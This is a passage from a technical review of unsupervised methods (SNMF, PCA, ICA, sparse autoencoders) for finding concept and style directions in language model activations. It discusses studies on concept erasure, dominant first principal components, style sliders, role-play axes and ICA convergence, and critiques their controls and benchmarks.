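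This is plausible, but they didn't test it. One could average only over the tokens that carry the concept and see whether the gap closes. Their contrast sets were also fairly weak. Each had 72 positive and 72 neutral sentences, about half the number people often recommend, and the prompt for the neutral sentences asked for an unrelated topic. The two sides weren't matched in subject, style or length. Pairs of the same sentence written with and without the concept might have done better.

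### How far the comparison can carry the claim

The choice of concepts probably matters more. Shafran and colleagues built difference-in-means vectors for the concepts that SNMF and the SAEs had already found, and judged each method's output against those descriptions. This was reasonable because unsupervised methods return their own lists of concepts, so there is no shared list to test them on. AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues whose prompts and scoring they borrowed, fixes its concepts in advance. But someone who wants to steer usually has a concept in mind already. The experiment doesn't measure how often 100 factors would include that concept. For most concepts they presumably rarely would, because 200 sentences can't cover much.

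The SAE comparison has a related weakness, because the 100 SNMF factors came from text about 20 recognisable concepts, while the 100 public SAE directions were a random sample from a much larger dictionary. That sample would include obscure directions and directions that respond to a concept without promoting it. Training difference-in-means on each method's list helps, because it shows how hard each list is for the same method, but it doesn't show how well the best SAE direction for a given concept would have steered.

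The test is somewhat circular in later layers because of how the directions were labelled. The researchers multiplied each direction by the model's output matrix to find the words it promotes or suppresses most, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from those words. The judge then checked whether steering with the direction produced text about those words. They treated all methods this way, so the ranking of methods may still hold, but the test is easier than steering towards a concept chosen beforehand.

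They also left out PCA and ICA because Wu and colleagues and an earlier SAE paper had found them weaker than SAEs at changing model behaviour. Those comparisons used other data, and the ranking might not hold on these 200 sentences, where small SAEs struggled. Liu and Han have since revived ICA. Without running PCA on the same matrix, one can't tell how much of SNMF's success comes from non-negative coefficients and sparse factors, and how much comes from factorising neuron activations on text written to show a few concepts.

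The factorisation used at most k = 400 directions in the detection tests and k = 100 in the steering test, whereas public SAEs have thousands of directions per layer. Shafran and colleagues say that a larger k would need more engineering, and that the multiplicative updates may become a limitation.

### Neuron groups inside neuron groups

A factor of neurons has an advantage over an arbitrary direction, which is that one can look at which neurons it contains. Shafran and colleagues used this to study how related concepts share neurons. They factorised the factors themselves, so that A ≈ Z₀Y₀ and Z₀ ≈ Z₁Y₁ give

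A ≈ Z₁Y₁Y₀

and continued with smaller values of k, going from 400 to 200, 100 and 50. Gradient descent then adjusted all the matrices together to reduce the remaining error. With fewer columns available at each level, similar factors have to merge. On 200 sentences about units of time in GPT-2 Small, factors for single days merged into "weekend" and "middle of the week", and then into "day of the week". In SAEs, researchers see the same thing in reverse. When they train a larger SAE, one direction often splits into several narrower ones.

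The factors for the days of the week shared a core of neurons. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the working days, and randomly chosen factors overlapped little with any of the day factors. To test whether these neurons affect the model's output, the researchers gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that" and amplified either the core or the neurons exclusive to one day. They then measured the change in each day's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

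Amplifying the core raised all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. A rise of 5.8 multiplies a word's odds relative to an unaffected word by about 330. Amplifying each day's exclusive neurons raised that day by less, from 0.5 for Tuesday to 4.5 for Thursday, and lowered the other days in 40 of 42 cases. The two exceptions were adjacent days, with Thursday's neurons raising Wednesday by 0.6 and Saturday's raising Sunday by 0.7.

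Tuesday's exclusive neurons mainly suppress other days. Amplifying them raised Tuesday by only 0.5 but lowered Monday by 3.3 and Saturday by 3.2. If the effects added up, amplifying these neurons together with the core would raise Tuesday by 6.2 and no other day by more than 3.6. This suggests that, for steering, dropping the core from a factor might make it more specific, and keeping only the core might make it broader. But the experiment covers one family of concepts in an old model and has no control with random neuron groups of the same size.

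A broader test covered Llama and Gemma. The researchers took 50 random nouns, looked up their parts and members in a database of common-sense relations (a tyre is part of a car), and had a language model write 873 sentences about them. They factorised the activations with k = 500 and k = 200, and linked each broad "parent" factor to the narrower "child" factors that contributed to it. Then they steered with each factor and measured what share of the words the children promoted most were also in the parent's top 50. It was 46% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for unrelated factors.

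Shafran and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the model and is not an artefact of the factorisation. I doubt their control, a comparison with unrelated factors, can establish that. The second factorisation chooses parents that can rebuild their children, so a parent is roughly like an average of its children, and steering with an average will tend to promote some of the same words as the children do. Parents made by merging children at random would be a fairer baseline.

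### Finding a named concept with SNMF

If SNMF returns whatever the text contains, one way to look for a particular concept is to feed in text about it. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, did this to erase knowledge from a model. For each of 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter, baseball and uranium, they took 300 sentences from related Wikipedia pages and 300 from random ones. They factorised the MLP activations of all 600 sentences at every layer, with k = 100 for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B and k = 200 for that of Llama-3.1-8B. To pick the relevant factors, they computed

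ρ = average coefficient on concept tokens / average coefficient on neutral tokens

and kept factors with ρ above 2 that a language model then confirmed were about the concept. One Harry Potter factor at layer 1 of Gemma had "Ministry", "Sorting", "Chamber" and "owls" among its top tokens.

Both sets of sentences go into the same factorisation, whereas a contrast-set method would subtract the neutral set's activations from the other's. The neutral text can then supply separate factors for grammar and general subject matter. The labels only help to choose among the finished factors, but someone still has to name the concept, as with a contrast set.

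Suslik and colleagues didn't add the directions to activations. They removed them from the weights, using a projection. For a weight matrix W and a unit direction f, the edit is

W ← W − δ(Wf)fᵀ

With δ = 1 this deletes the part of W that lies along f. They also tried larger values, up to 10, which overshoot. They edited the selected neurons' input weights, which read from the residual stream, and their output weights, which write to it. Editing only the input weights tended to erase more than editing only the output weights.

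The paper's main result comes from EMBER, a separate step that factorises the token embeddings (the model's initial vectors for each token) and allows coefficients of either sign. The table shows accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. CRISP fine-tunes the model to suppress SAE directions linked to the concept, and RMU fine-tunes it to push its activations on concept text towards random vectors.

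| Method | Gemma: concept | Gemma: similar topics | Llama: concept | Llama: similar topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 73.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% | 92.4% |
| SNMF | 43.7% | 69.9% | 43.8% | 75.1% |
| SNMF + EMBER | 37.7% | 77.8% | 29.1% | 76.4% |
| CRISP | 32.9% | 70.9% | 36.9% | 76.6% |
| RMU | 43.4% | 72.4% | 22.8% | 78.0% |

SNMF found directions that matter for the concept, since removing them lowered the model's score by 30 to 40 points. Removing them also damaged knowledge of similar topics, such as other fantasy novels when the target was Harry Potter. The damage was larger on open-ended questions, where accuracy on similar topics fell from 82% to 48% in Gemma and from 79% to 53% in Llama. CRISP and RMU did even more damage there, though they also erased more of the target. The steering score in the earlier study would miss these side effects because it only measures whether the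 text is fluent and expresses the concept.

Knowledge removed with SNMF was harder to restore than knowledge removed with CRISP or RMU. Fine-tuning the edited models on paragraphs about the concept that didn't contain the answers to the test questions raised accuracy on a subset of five concepts in Llama from 45% to 54% after SNMF, from 33% to 74% after CRISP and from 23% to 68% after RMU. Across five random seeds, which changed both the starting values and the neutral sentences, SNMF's accuracy on the concept varied by only about 3 to 4 points. So the procedure reliably finds factors that carry the concept, though they also carry some related knowledge.

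## What do the principal components of activations correspond to?

PCA returns the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so the meaning of its components depends on which vectors go in. A column of the matrix A can be the activation of a single token of general text, the average over a whole completion, or the average over everything a model writes while playing one character. (It can also be the difference between two paired examples, but then one needs a contrast set again.)

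Averaging activations over each text changes which principal components come first, because tokens differ far more than texts do. Suppose activations have a variance of 50 along a direction that separates punctuation from nouns, while the average formality of a text has a variance of 1. PCA on single tokens ranks punctuation first. If we average over 200 tokens per text and the tokens vary independently, the punctuation variance falls to 50/200 = 0.25 while the formality variance stays at 1, so PCA ranks formality first.

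### General text and its few enormous activations

PCA on single-token activations usually finds a direction less informative than one that tracks punctuation. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ran PCA on middle-layer activations from ten models, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B, on Wikipedia text. The first component explained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

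A handful of tokens with huge values in a few entries of their activations can dominate the variance, because variance depends on squared distances. Early MLP blocks write these values, which turn the tokens into "attention sinks" that later layers attend to whatever the text is about. For example, suppose 990 ordinary tokens have activations 10 units from their average in scattered directions, and 10 tokens lie 300 units away in one shared direction. The 10 tokens are 1% of the data, but their shared direction holds 90% of the variance.

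The first principal component often dominates because of the first token. When Delisle and Tan excluded that token, the component's share of the variance fell from 96.7% to 3.9% in GPT-2 and from 96.6% to 2.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. It also stayed at 91% in Llama when the text had no start marker, presumably because other tokens then become the attention sinks.

The first principal component carries very little information about the text. In Pythia-1.4B, its coefficient was almost perfectly correlated (above 0.999) with the length of the activation vector. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on four tasks covering sentiment, news topic and emotion. Given the whole activation, the classifiers averaged 79% to 86% accuracy, depending on the model, and removing the first component barely changed this. Given only the first component, they averaged 38% to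 40%, little better than guessing.

The models still depend on this component, though. Setting its coefficient to the average value raised Qwen's next-token loss from 2.58 to 8.44 and GPT-2's from 3.93 to 4.73. In GPT-2, giving each token the average coefficient for its position in the text reversed nearly all of the increase, so the model relies on the coefficient's typical value at each position but hardly on its variation between texts. Steering along such a component would probably ruin the model's output before it changed its topic.

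Skipping the first component and reading the next few doesn't solve the problem either, because the remaining variance is spread over a great many directions. Delisle and Tan measured how much of it is left unexplained by 64 coefficients per token. They tried the next 64 principal components, the best 64 components chosen separately for each token, and an SAE with 64 active directions:

| Model | First component's share of variance | Unexplained: next 64 components | Unexplained: best 64 per token | Unexplained: SAE |
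|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 52% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 59% | 47% | 32% |

The last three columns leave out the first component. The SAE has an advantage because it has four times as many directions available as the activation has entries. But the table shows that no short list of principal components summarises general text.

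### The same tokens distort other methods

Any method that minimises squared error will put most of its effort into the direction with most of the variance. SAEs do rebuild the first component almost perfectly, and this hides how badly they do on the rest. If the first component has a share w of the variance and its error is close to zero, then

total unexplained share ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest

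In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.89%. An SAE that missed a third of everything else still reported 99.96% of the variance explained.

The first component also distorts which directions an SAE learns. A Top-k SAE can reconstruct this component from one direction that points along it, or from several that point partly along it and cancel out elsewhere. Both solutions give the same training loss, so SAEs with different random starts find different ones. Removing one of the several directions leaves the others uncancelled and damages the model's predictions, which makes that direction look important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 directions that looked most important had no counterpart in a second SAE trained on the same data.

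This matters when picking directions from such a ranking to change a model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan tested the effect on verb agreement. They picked five directions from the top 50 and replaced their coefficients with those from a sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or the reverse. An edit succeeded if the model switched between "is" and "are", and did not switch when only an irrelevant noun had changed. In Pythia-1.4B, the success rate was 0% with the ordinary ranking and 32% after they excluded directions partly aligned with the first component. The gains were smaller in GPT-2 (0% to 9%) and Qwen (0% to 4%). In Gemma-2-2B, where the first component is less dominant, the rate was about 65% either way.

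A simple remedy is to subtract the first component before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 directions that recur across random starts from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Another is to drop tokens with extreme activations. In Qwen3-8B, removing the 0.8% of tokens with the largest-norm activations cut the first component's share at one layer from 99.7% to 2.9%. SNMF and K-means also minimise squared error, so similar precautions seem sensible when running them on the residual stream.

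### Thirty answers to one prompt

Another way round the problem is to hold the subject fixed and compare whole texts. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, did this with 20 prompts, such as a request for a short message congratulating a team on a project launch. For each prompt, their procedure runs as follows:

1. Sample 30 completions at temperature 0.9, which makes the model's word choices more varied than usual.
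2. Run each completion through the model again and average the activations of its tokens at the second-to-last layer, leaving out the prompt. This gives 30 vectors.
3. Run PCA on the 30 vectors and keep the top two components.
4. Steer the model along each component with strengths of +0.6 and −0.6, which gives two contrasting texts.
5. Have another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, read the two texts, name the main stylistic difference in one word, and decide which text has more of it.

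For the launch message, one component separated a chatty note that opened with "Hey Team!" from one addressed to "esteemed colleagues". The judge labelled this component "Formality". The model had received the same prompt all 30 times, and nobody had specified formality as a direction to look for.

To test whether people care about these components, Mallavarapu and Gu asked eight annotators to list up to five style controls they would want for each prompt, before showing them any components. The annotators made 245 distinct requests. A sentence encoder turned the requests and the component labels into vectors, and a component counted as a match if its label had a cosine similarity of at least 0.65 with a request. With Qwen3.5-4B, an average of 72.8% of components matched across nine random seeds.

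That figure depends on the threshold. In a single-seed sweep, precision was 62.5% at 0.65, 35% at 0.85 and 25% when labels had to match exactly. A looser threshold is reasonable, since "sarcasm" and "snarkiness" should count as the same request, but it also makes accidental matches more likely.

Recall, the average share of an annotator's requests that the two components covered, was 43.6%. Mallavarapu and Gu compare this with a ceiling of about 51.7%, because a typical annotator listed about four controls and two components can't cover them all. But this doesn't fit well with only 72.8% of components matching anything, which should limit recall to about 38% even if every annotator had asked for every matched component. One component must sometimes have counted for several requests, which would make the ceiling higher than 51.7%, so the precision figure is safer to rely on.

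The annotators also rated how well each label described its pair of steered texts, and 75.6% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. This is limited evidence that the components themselves are meaningful, because the judge wrote each label after reading the two texts, and steering with a random vector of the same length would also have produced two texts with some difference to describe. Without that control, the ratings mainly show that the judge describes differences well.

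For comparison, Mallavarapu and Gu embedded the same 30 completions with the sentence encoder and ran PCA on the embeddings. The components mostly picked up length and shared vocabulary, and precision was 38.4%. So the activations seem to contain stylistic structure that is hard to get from the surface of the text. The comparison may slightly favour the activations, though. A direction from another model's embedding space can't be used to steer the model, so the judge can't have labelled the two kinds of component from texts made in the same way.

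The labels were fairly stable. Across the nine seeds, 82.5% of them reappeared among the top two components for the same prompt. Mallavarapu and Gu compared only the labels, not the vectors, so two rather different directions could both count as "Formality".

The method failed on DeepSeek-7B-Chat, an older model. Precision was 35.3%, below the text-only baseline, and the leading components mostly tracked formatting and sentence structure. Mallavarapu and Gu suggest that the model's training emphasised format, and that lower components, which they didn't examine, may capture style. They also tried only one layer, so another might have worked better. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, and a model's answers to one prompt may vary more in layout than in style.

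### Sliders in a writing tool

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, built a writing tool around the same idea. For each prompt, the tool shows up to three components as sliders next to the draft. It steers at layer 21 of Qwen3.5-4B, since a pilot had shown that layers 18 to 24 changed the text visibly without ruining it. The formula is

h′ = h + ‖h‖(α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃)

where each v is a component of length 1 and each α is the position of a slider, from −1.5 to 1.5. Multiplying by ‖h‖, the length of the activation, makes the push proportional to what is already there. (The earlier paper writes the formula without this factor, but a push of 0.6 units would be tiny next to most activations, so the code presumably included it.)

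The tool also labels components differently. The judge reads the sampled, unsteered completions that lie furthest apart along the component. This is a better test because the slider then has to reproduce a difference the judge found in ordinary output.

Sixteen people revised five drafts with the sliders and five with follow-up prompts. They took 3.2 minutes per task with the sliders and 5.7 with prompts, and all of them found the sliders less mentally demanding. All 16 said the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, and 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt. One participant wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable and was pleased to find a slider called "Dissonance". They said they hadn't known how to describe the effect, which they would have needed to do to build a contrast set for it.

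The 16 participants were less sure that the sliders were precise. When asked whether a slider changed only what its label described, their median rating was 4.5 out of 7, which was not reliably above neutral. The labels also overlapped. The three sliders for a description of a night market were "Vivid", "Sensational" and "Atmosphere", which shows that perpendicular directions needn't correspond to separate ideas.

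Users could type in a style that the sliders lacked, and the tool then had a model write contrasting descriptions and built a difference-in-means vector from them. Five people used this option. The participants split eight to eight on which interface they would prefer for their own writing, and most of those who preferred prompts said that they could explain exactly what they wanted.

The study compared sliders with prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from PCA rather than from having sliders. A small follow-up compared the PCA labels with style controls suggested by a commercial chat model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Eight new participants judged a similar share of each useful (81% for PCA and 84% for the chat model), but they more often described the PCA labels as both useful and unexpected (29% compared with 17%). They only read the labels and didn't use the sliders, so contrast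 vectors built for the chat model's suggestions might steer as well as the PCA components or better.

### Averages over hundreds of characters

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) averaged activations much more heavily before running PCA. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each played 275 roles, including a reviewer, a jester and a ghost. In each role, the model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, giving 1,200 responses per role. A judge model removed the responses that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the remaining responses. They kept separate averages for full and partial role-play, so each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors for PCA.

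Because so much had been averaged away, 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, were enough to explain 70% of the variance among roles. But all the components together explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in the models' ordinary chat responses.

The first component had fantastical characters such as the bard and the ghost at one end and roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. It ordered the roles almost identically in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Lu and colleagues also projected the model's default responses, given without any role, onto the components. The default lay only 3% of the way in from the extreme role on the first component, but nowhere near the end of any of the next nine. They concluded that the first component measures how close the model is to its usual assistant character. The later components were harder to name and differed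 more between models.

For most of their steering experiments, however, Lu and colleagues used a contrast vector instead of the first component. They subtracted the average activation over the fully played roles from the average default activation, and called the result the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer, so the two directions could be up to 45 degrees apart. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human name or a life history, and at high strengths Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

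They also used the axis to limit activations instead of shifting them all by the same amount:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

The formula leaves an activation h unchanged if its projection h·v is above the threshold τ, and otherwise adds enough of v to raise the projection to τ. For example, if τ is 5 and the projection is 2, it adds 3v. Applying the formula at 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama cut harmful responses to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

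Lu and colleagues repeated the experiments with the first component in place of the contrast vector. Plain steering had similar effects, and in Qwen the component produced nonsense less often than the contrast vector at high strengths. Limiting activations along the component was less effective at preventing harmful answers. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first component didn't clearly separate assistant-like roles from the others, and steering the base model with it gave ambiguous results. They therefore recommend the contrast vector for other models, where the first component may correspond to something else.

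## What do independent components find that principal components miss?

PCA ranks directions by variance, so it can miss rare concepts. A concept that appears in one token out of a hundred may add little variance even if it matters a great deal to the text. ICA can find such concepts because it is based on the shape of the distribution along a direction, regardless of its variance.

Take two directions in a model's activations. Along the first, the coefficients follow a bell curve with a variance of 50. Along the second, they follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, except that legal language adds 10 units in 1% of tokens. The second direction has a variance of only about 2, so it comes far below the first in PCA. But its distribution has a long tail, which excess kurtosis measures:

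excess kurtosis = average of (s − s̄)⁴ / (average of (s − s̄)²)² − 3

Here s is the coefficient and s̄ is its average. The result is 0 for a bell curve of any width and about 23.5 for the second direction. Doubling every coefficient would quadruple the variance but leave the kurtosis unchanged.

A direction with a long-tailed distribution of activations should be more likely to represent a single concept, because mixing many concepts makes the distribution look more like a bell curve. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports that in Pythia-70M, a small research model, directions with higher kurtosis (heavier tails) were somewhat easier for a language model to describe. The correlation was weak (0.24 in the paper's text and 0.15 in its table).

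### FastICA, step by step

FastICA, which Aapo Hyvärinen published in 1999, is the usual algorithm for finding these directions:

1. Subtract the average activation μ from each activation x.
2. Whiten the result, z = K(x − μ), where K is the whitening matrix.
3. Start from random perpendicular directions q of length 1, and update each one:

   q ← average of z·tanh(q·z) − q × average of (1 − tanh²(q·z))

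4. Adjust all the updated directions together so that they are perpendicular and have length 1 again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the directions stop turning.

The function tanh is the slope of log cosh, which is used to measure distance from a bell curve. In the toy example, whitening turned four activations into the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose sides correspond to the two concepts. Starting from q = (0.8, 0.6), one update gives (0.99, −0.13) and a second gives (1.00, 0.00), which is the direction of one of the sides.

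Log cosh grows roughly linearly for large values, so a few extreme tokens affect its average less than they would affect the average of a fourth power. After whitening, a concept that is either present or absent, and present in 1% of tokens, has an average log cosh of about 0.10, far below the 0.375 of a normal distribution. Liu and Han write the goal as maximising this average, which taken literally would avoid rare concepts. The update rule can still find them because it settles on directions where the average is unusually low as well as unusually high.

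### Reading and writing maps

Stacking the final directions as the rows of a matrix W gives two maps:

s = R(x − μ), with R = WK

x ≈ μ + Ds, with D = R⁺

Each row of the reading map R is a component's reading vector, and each column of the writing map D is a component's writing vector, the one to add when steering. R⁺ is the pseudoinverse of R, which equals the ordinary inverse when there are as many components as entries in the activation vector.

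A writing direction has a simple relation to difference-in-means. Whitening makes the coefficients uncorrelated, with variance 1, so column j of D is

dⱼ = average of sⱼ(x − μ)

The writing direction dⱼ is an average of activations weighted by how active the component is. If sⱼ took only two values, "present" and "absent", dⱼ would point the same way as the average activation of the present tokens minus that of the absent ones. So the reading map labels the tokens, and the writing direction is what difference-in-means would return from those labels.

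### Making it converge on a language model

Liu and Han fitted a separate ICA to each residual-stream layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million activations per layer. Ordinary FastICA often failed its standard convergence test, which requires every component's direction to turn by less than about 0.8 degrees between iterations (1 minus the absolute cosine similarity must be below 0.0001).

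They made three changes. They first divided each activation by its length, so that the few enormous activations that dominate PCA have no more weight than the others. If a fit still failed the strict rule, they accepted it when 95% of its components had settled, and marked the rest as unstable. If that failed too, they halved the number of components and tried again, down to a minimum of 16. The effects of the first two changes on GPT-2 Small were:

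| Fit on one million activations | Layers accepted, out of 12 | Total iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, strict rule | 2 | 3,492 |
| Length-normalised, strict rule | 8 | 3,107 |
| Raw activations, 95% rule as fallback | 6 | 2,954 |
| Length-normalised, 95% rule as fallback | 10 | 2,741 |

An algorithm can converge without finding the right directions. The normalised fits converged at 9 of the 12 layers with only 1,000 activations, which is hardly enough to determine 768 directions. A later release, *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, lists all 2,304 components at every layer of Gemma and exactly 50 iterations for each, which looks like a fixed number of iterations with no convergence test.

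### What the components respond to

Some components track a topic across several words. Component 67 at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small stayed near zero in a sentence about studying at a library. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, it rose at "bank" and stayed active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

Most components are more local than that. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text each one needs. For the tokens where a component was strongest, they cut the text to the last one, two, three or more tokens and recorded the shortest version in which the component was still among the 15 strongest with the same sign. Components with higher kurtosis needed less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 across the three models. This matters for steering because a style such as formality affects nearly every token of a text slightly and may not produce a long tail. PCA on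 whole-text averages found formality easily, and ICA on single tokens may be worse at it.

For a human audit, the researchers drew 50 converged components at random from each model. Expert annotators read each component's strongest examples, proposed a label, and tested it on sentences written to activate the component and matched sentences written not to activate it. One GPT-2 component scored −22.7 on "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball" and +1.5 when "through" replaced it. The annotators labelled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium confidence and 7 with low confidence, while 8 remained unclear. A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels on new sentences and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

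These are good numbers, but nobody labelled PCA components, SAE directions or random directions under the same protocol, so the audit can't show that ICA components are easier to interpret. The second expert also saw the first expert's label before testing it. Of the 150 components, 98 concerned a word, a short phrase or a surface form such as an initial letter, and such components are of limited use for steering a model's style or behaviour.

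The audit supports using kurtosis as a filter. Annotators gave high-confidence labels to 126 of the 140 components with an excess kurtosis above 1.2, but to only one of the ten at or below that value. This fits a remark in *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024) that ICA returns components of pure noise when asked for more components than the data has real sources. Someone short of time could label the high-kurtosis components first.

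### Predicting a topic from a few coefficients

Liu and Han tested the components without human labels, using two parts of the benchmark *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). The first, sparse probing, measures how well a few coefficients predict whether a text is about a given topic, such as world news. The test averages each coefficient over a text's tokens and picks the k coefficients whose averages differ most between texts on the topic and other texts. It then trains a linear classifier, called a probe, on those k averages and measures its accuracy on new texts. Because ICA and PCA coefficients can be negative, Liu and Han split each into a positive and a negative half so that the test could select either half.

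They compared ICA with PCA, large public SAEs, smaller Matryoshka SAEs and *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*. Matryoshka training makes the first part of an SAE's dictionary usable by itself. ITDA skips neural-network training and builds a dictionary from actual activations, adding those that the current dictionary reconstructs badly.

ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and beat PCA and ITDA in all three models, averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model. It also beat the smaller Matryoshka SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, the only layer where Liu and Han tested them. They give the accuracies only as curves, so the exact margins are hard to state. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that sparse probing separates SAE designs poorly, with scores in a narrow range.

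ICA's advantage over PCA is that it gathers what the model represents about a topic into a few coefficients instead of spreading it over many. When ICA keeps every dimension, it contains the same information as PCA, because it only rescales and rotates the principal components. A probe that could use all the coefficients should therefore do about equally well with either.

### Removing a topic without disturbing others

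The second test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), asks whether one can remove a topic from an activation and leave the others alone. It uses sets of classes, such as five professions in short biographies or five product categories in reviews, and trains one probe per class. For each class it finds the N coefficients that matter most to the probe, sets them to zero, rebuilds the activation, and measures how far every probe's accuracy falls:

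TPP = average fall for the targeted class − average fall for the other classes

If removing the "filmmaker" coefficients lowers the filmmaker probe from 95% to 70% and the other four by 2 points each, the score is 25 − 2 = 23 points.

ICA beat the public SAEs in all three models when N, the number of directions removed, was small or moderate. Removing a few components lowered the target probe sharply and hardly affected the others. As N grew, the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook ICA. The project page, ICA Lens' *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, explains that at N = 500 the edit removes a large share of ICA's components. In GPT-2 Small, ICA has at most 768 components, or 1,536 halves, so 500 halves is about a third of the total, compared with 3% for an SAE with 16,000 directions.

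The size of the SAEs may also explain ICA's early lead. Large SAEs tend to split one concept into many narrow directions, so removing five of them removes only part of the concept. Karvonen and colleagues found that TPP scores fell as the public SAEs for Gemma grew from 16,000 to a million directions. An SAE with as few directions as ICA would make a fairer comparison, but Liu and Han used only the public SAEs in their TPP test. They also left PCA out of this test, so it doesn't show whether ICA removes topics more cleanly than PCA. They caution that TPP can be sensitive to the benchmark's settings.

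Neither test shows that the components can steer a model. The probes are applied directly to the edited activation, and the model never continues its computation from there, so an edit could score high and still have little effect on the text. TPP also sets coefficients to zero, which is already close to their value on most tokens, whereas steering raises them on tokens where the concept was absent. Liu and Han didn't use any component to steer generated text and list this as future work.

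### Overlap with SAE directions

For each ICA writing direction, Liu and Han looked for the public SAE direction at the same layer with the highest absolute cosine similarity. Most matches were moderate. Among the 50 audited components in each model, the median similarity was 0.44 in GPT-2, 0.43 in Gemma and 0.42 in Qwen, and the highest was between 0.68 and 0.75. A random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.15 with the nearest of 30,000 other random directions, and a random direction in Gemma would have about 0.09 with the nearest of 16,000. The typical match is therefore far above chance, but the worst ones (0.10 and 0.09) are not.

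An independent component and an SAE direction can detect the same concept even when they are only moderately similar. The SAE direction nearest to GPT-2's "after" component had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 with it, an angle of about 64 degrees, yet it was the most active SAE direction on the component's strongest example. Nobody has tested which of the two directions steers better.

Comparing the two lists also cast doubt on some SAE labels. Neuronpedia described one Gemma direction as "positive affirmations and encouragement", while the annotators labelled the closest ICA component "female-centered narrative". The SAE direction scored 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who loves books, travel and beauty, 77 on the same sentence about a man, and 41 on one about a man who loves cars and football.

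### Why earlier work set ICA aside

ICA's poor reputation comes mostly from the SAE paper by Cunningham and colleagues. They had GPT-4 describe each direction from the examples that activated it most strongly, then had a second model use the description to predict the direction's activity on other text. Each direction's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. SAEs scored clearly higher than the other methods in the early layers of Pythia-70M, but ICA was the best of the others and about matched the SAEs at layer 4. ICA did worse in an earlier post from the same project, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, where neither ICA nor PCA directions beat single neurons on one layer's MLP activations. Later researchers, including Shafran and colleagues in their steering comparison, cited such results as grounds for leaving ICA out.

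In a comment under the forum post *Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable directions*, a co-author said that the team had found no working GPU version of ICA for the 2023 fits, so it used a slower standard one on 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders received. Lack of data probably doesn't fully explain the 2023 result, though, because Cunningham and colleagues still gave ICA about 4 million residual-stream activations, four times as many as Liu and Han used. Failure to converge is a more likely explanation, since fits to raw activations met the strict convergence rule at only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Liu and Han could have settled the question by rerunning the 2023 scoring with their own fits, but they didn't.

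Another objection was theoretical, so better software doesn't remove it. Barez and colleagues point out that classical ICA assumes the sources are independent and exactly equal in number to the dimensions, and that a language model's concepts probably meet neither condition.

### Turning a component into a steering direction

Before steering with a component, one has to determine its sign. FastICA starts from random directions, so whether a concept ends up at the positive or negative end is arbitrary. GPT-2's "after" component is strongly negative on "after", so steering towards that word would need a negative strength α. Usually only one end is meaningful, and each component can be flipped so that its long tail is positive.

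The strength also needs care, because Liu and Han fitted ICA to activations of length 1. To use a writing direction on an ordinary activation h, one would have to scale it up again, for example with

h′ = h + α‖h‖dⱼ

Each coefficient has a variance of 1, so α is in units of standard deviations. The scores on real text give a natural upper limit for α. An α of 22 in the right direction would add about as much of the "after" component as the word produces.

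The limit on the number of components is harder to overcome. ICA can find at most 2,304 per layer in Gemma 2 2B, so a concept someone wants may be missing or mixed into another. The project's list of *Future projects* includes fitting ICA separately to different collections of text, since each may bring out different directions in the same activation space. Someone looking for legal language could fit it to a mixture of contracts and ordinary prose, much as Suslik and colleagues did with SNMF and Wikipedia pages.

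## What do larger dictionaries and local factorisations add?

A sparse dictionary can have more directions than an activation has entries, while ICA can't. Another way to avoid this limit is to divide the activations into regions and give each region a few directions.

### Room for more directions than entries

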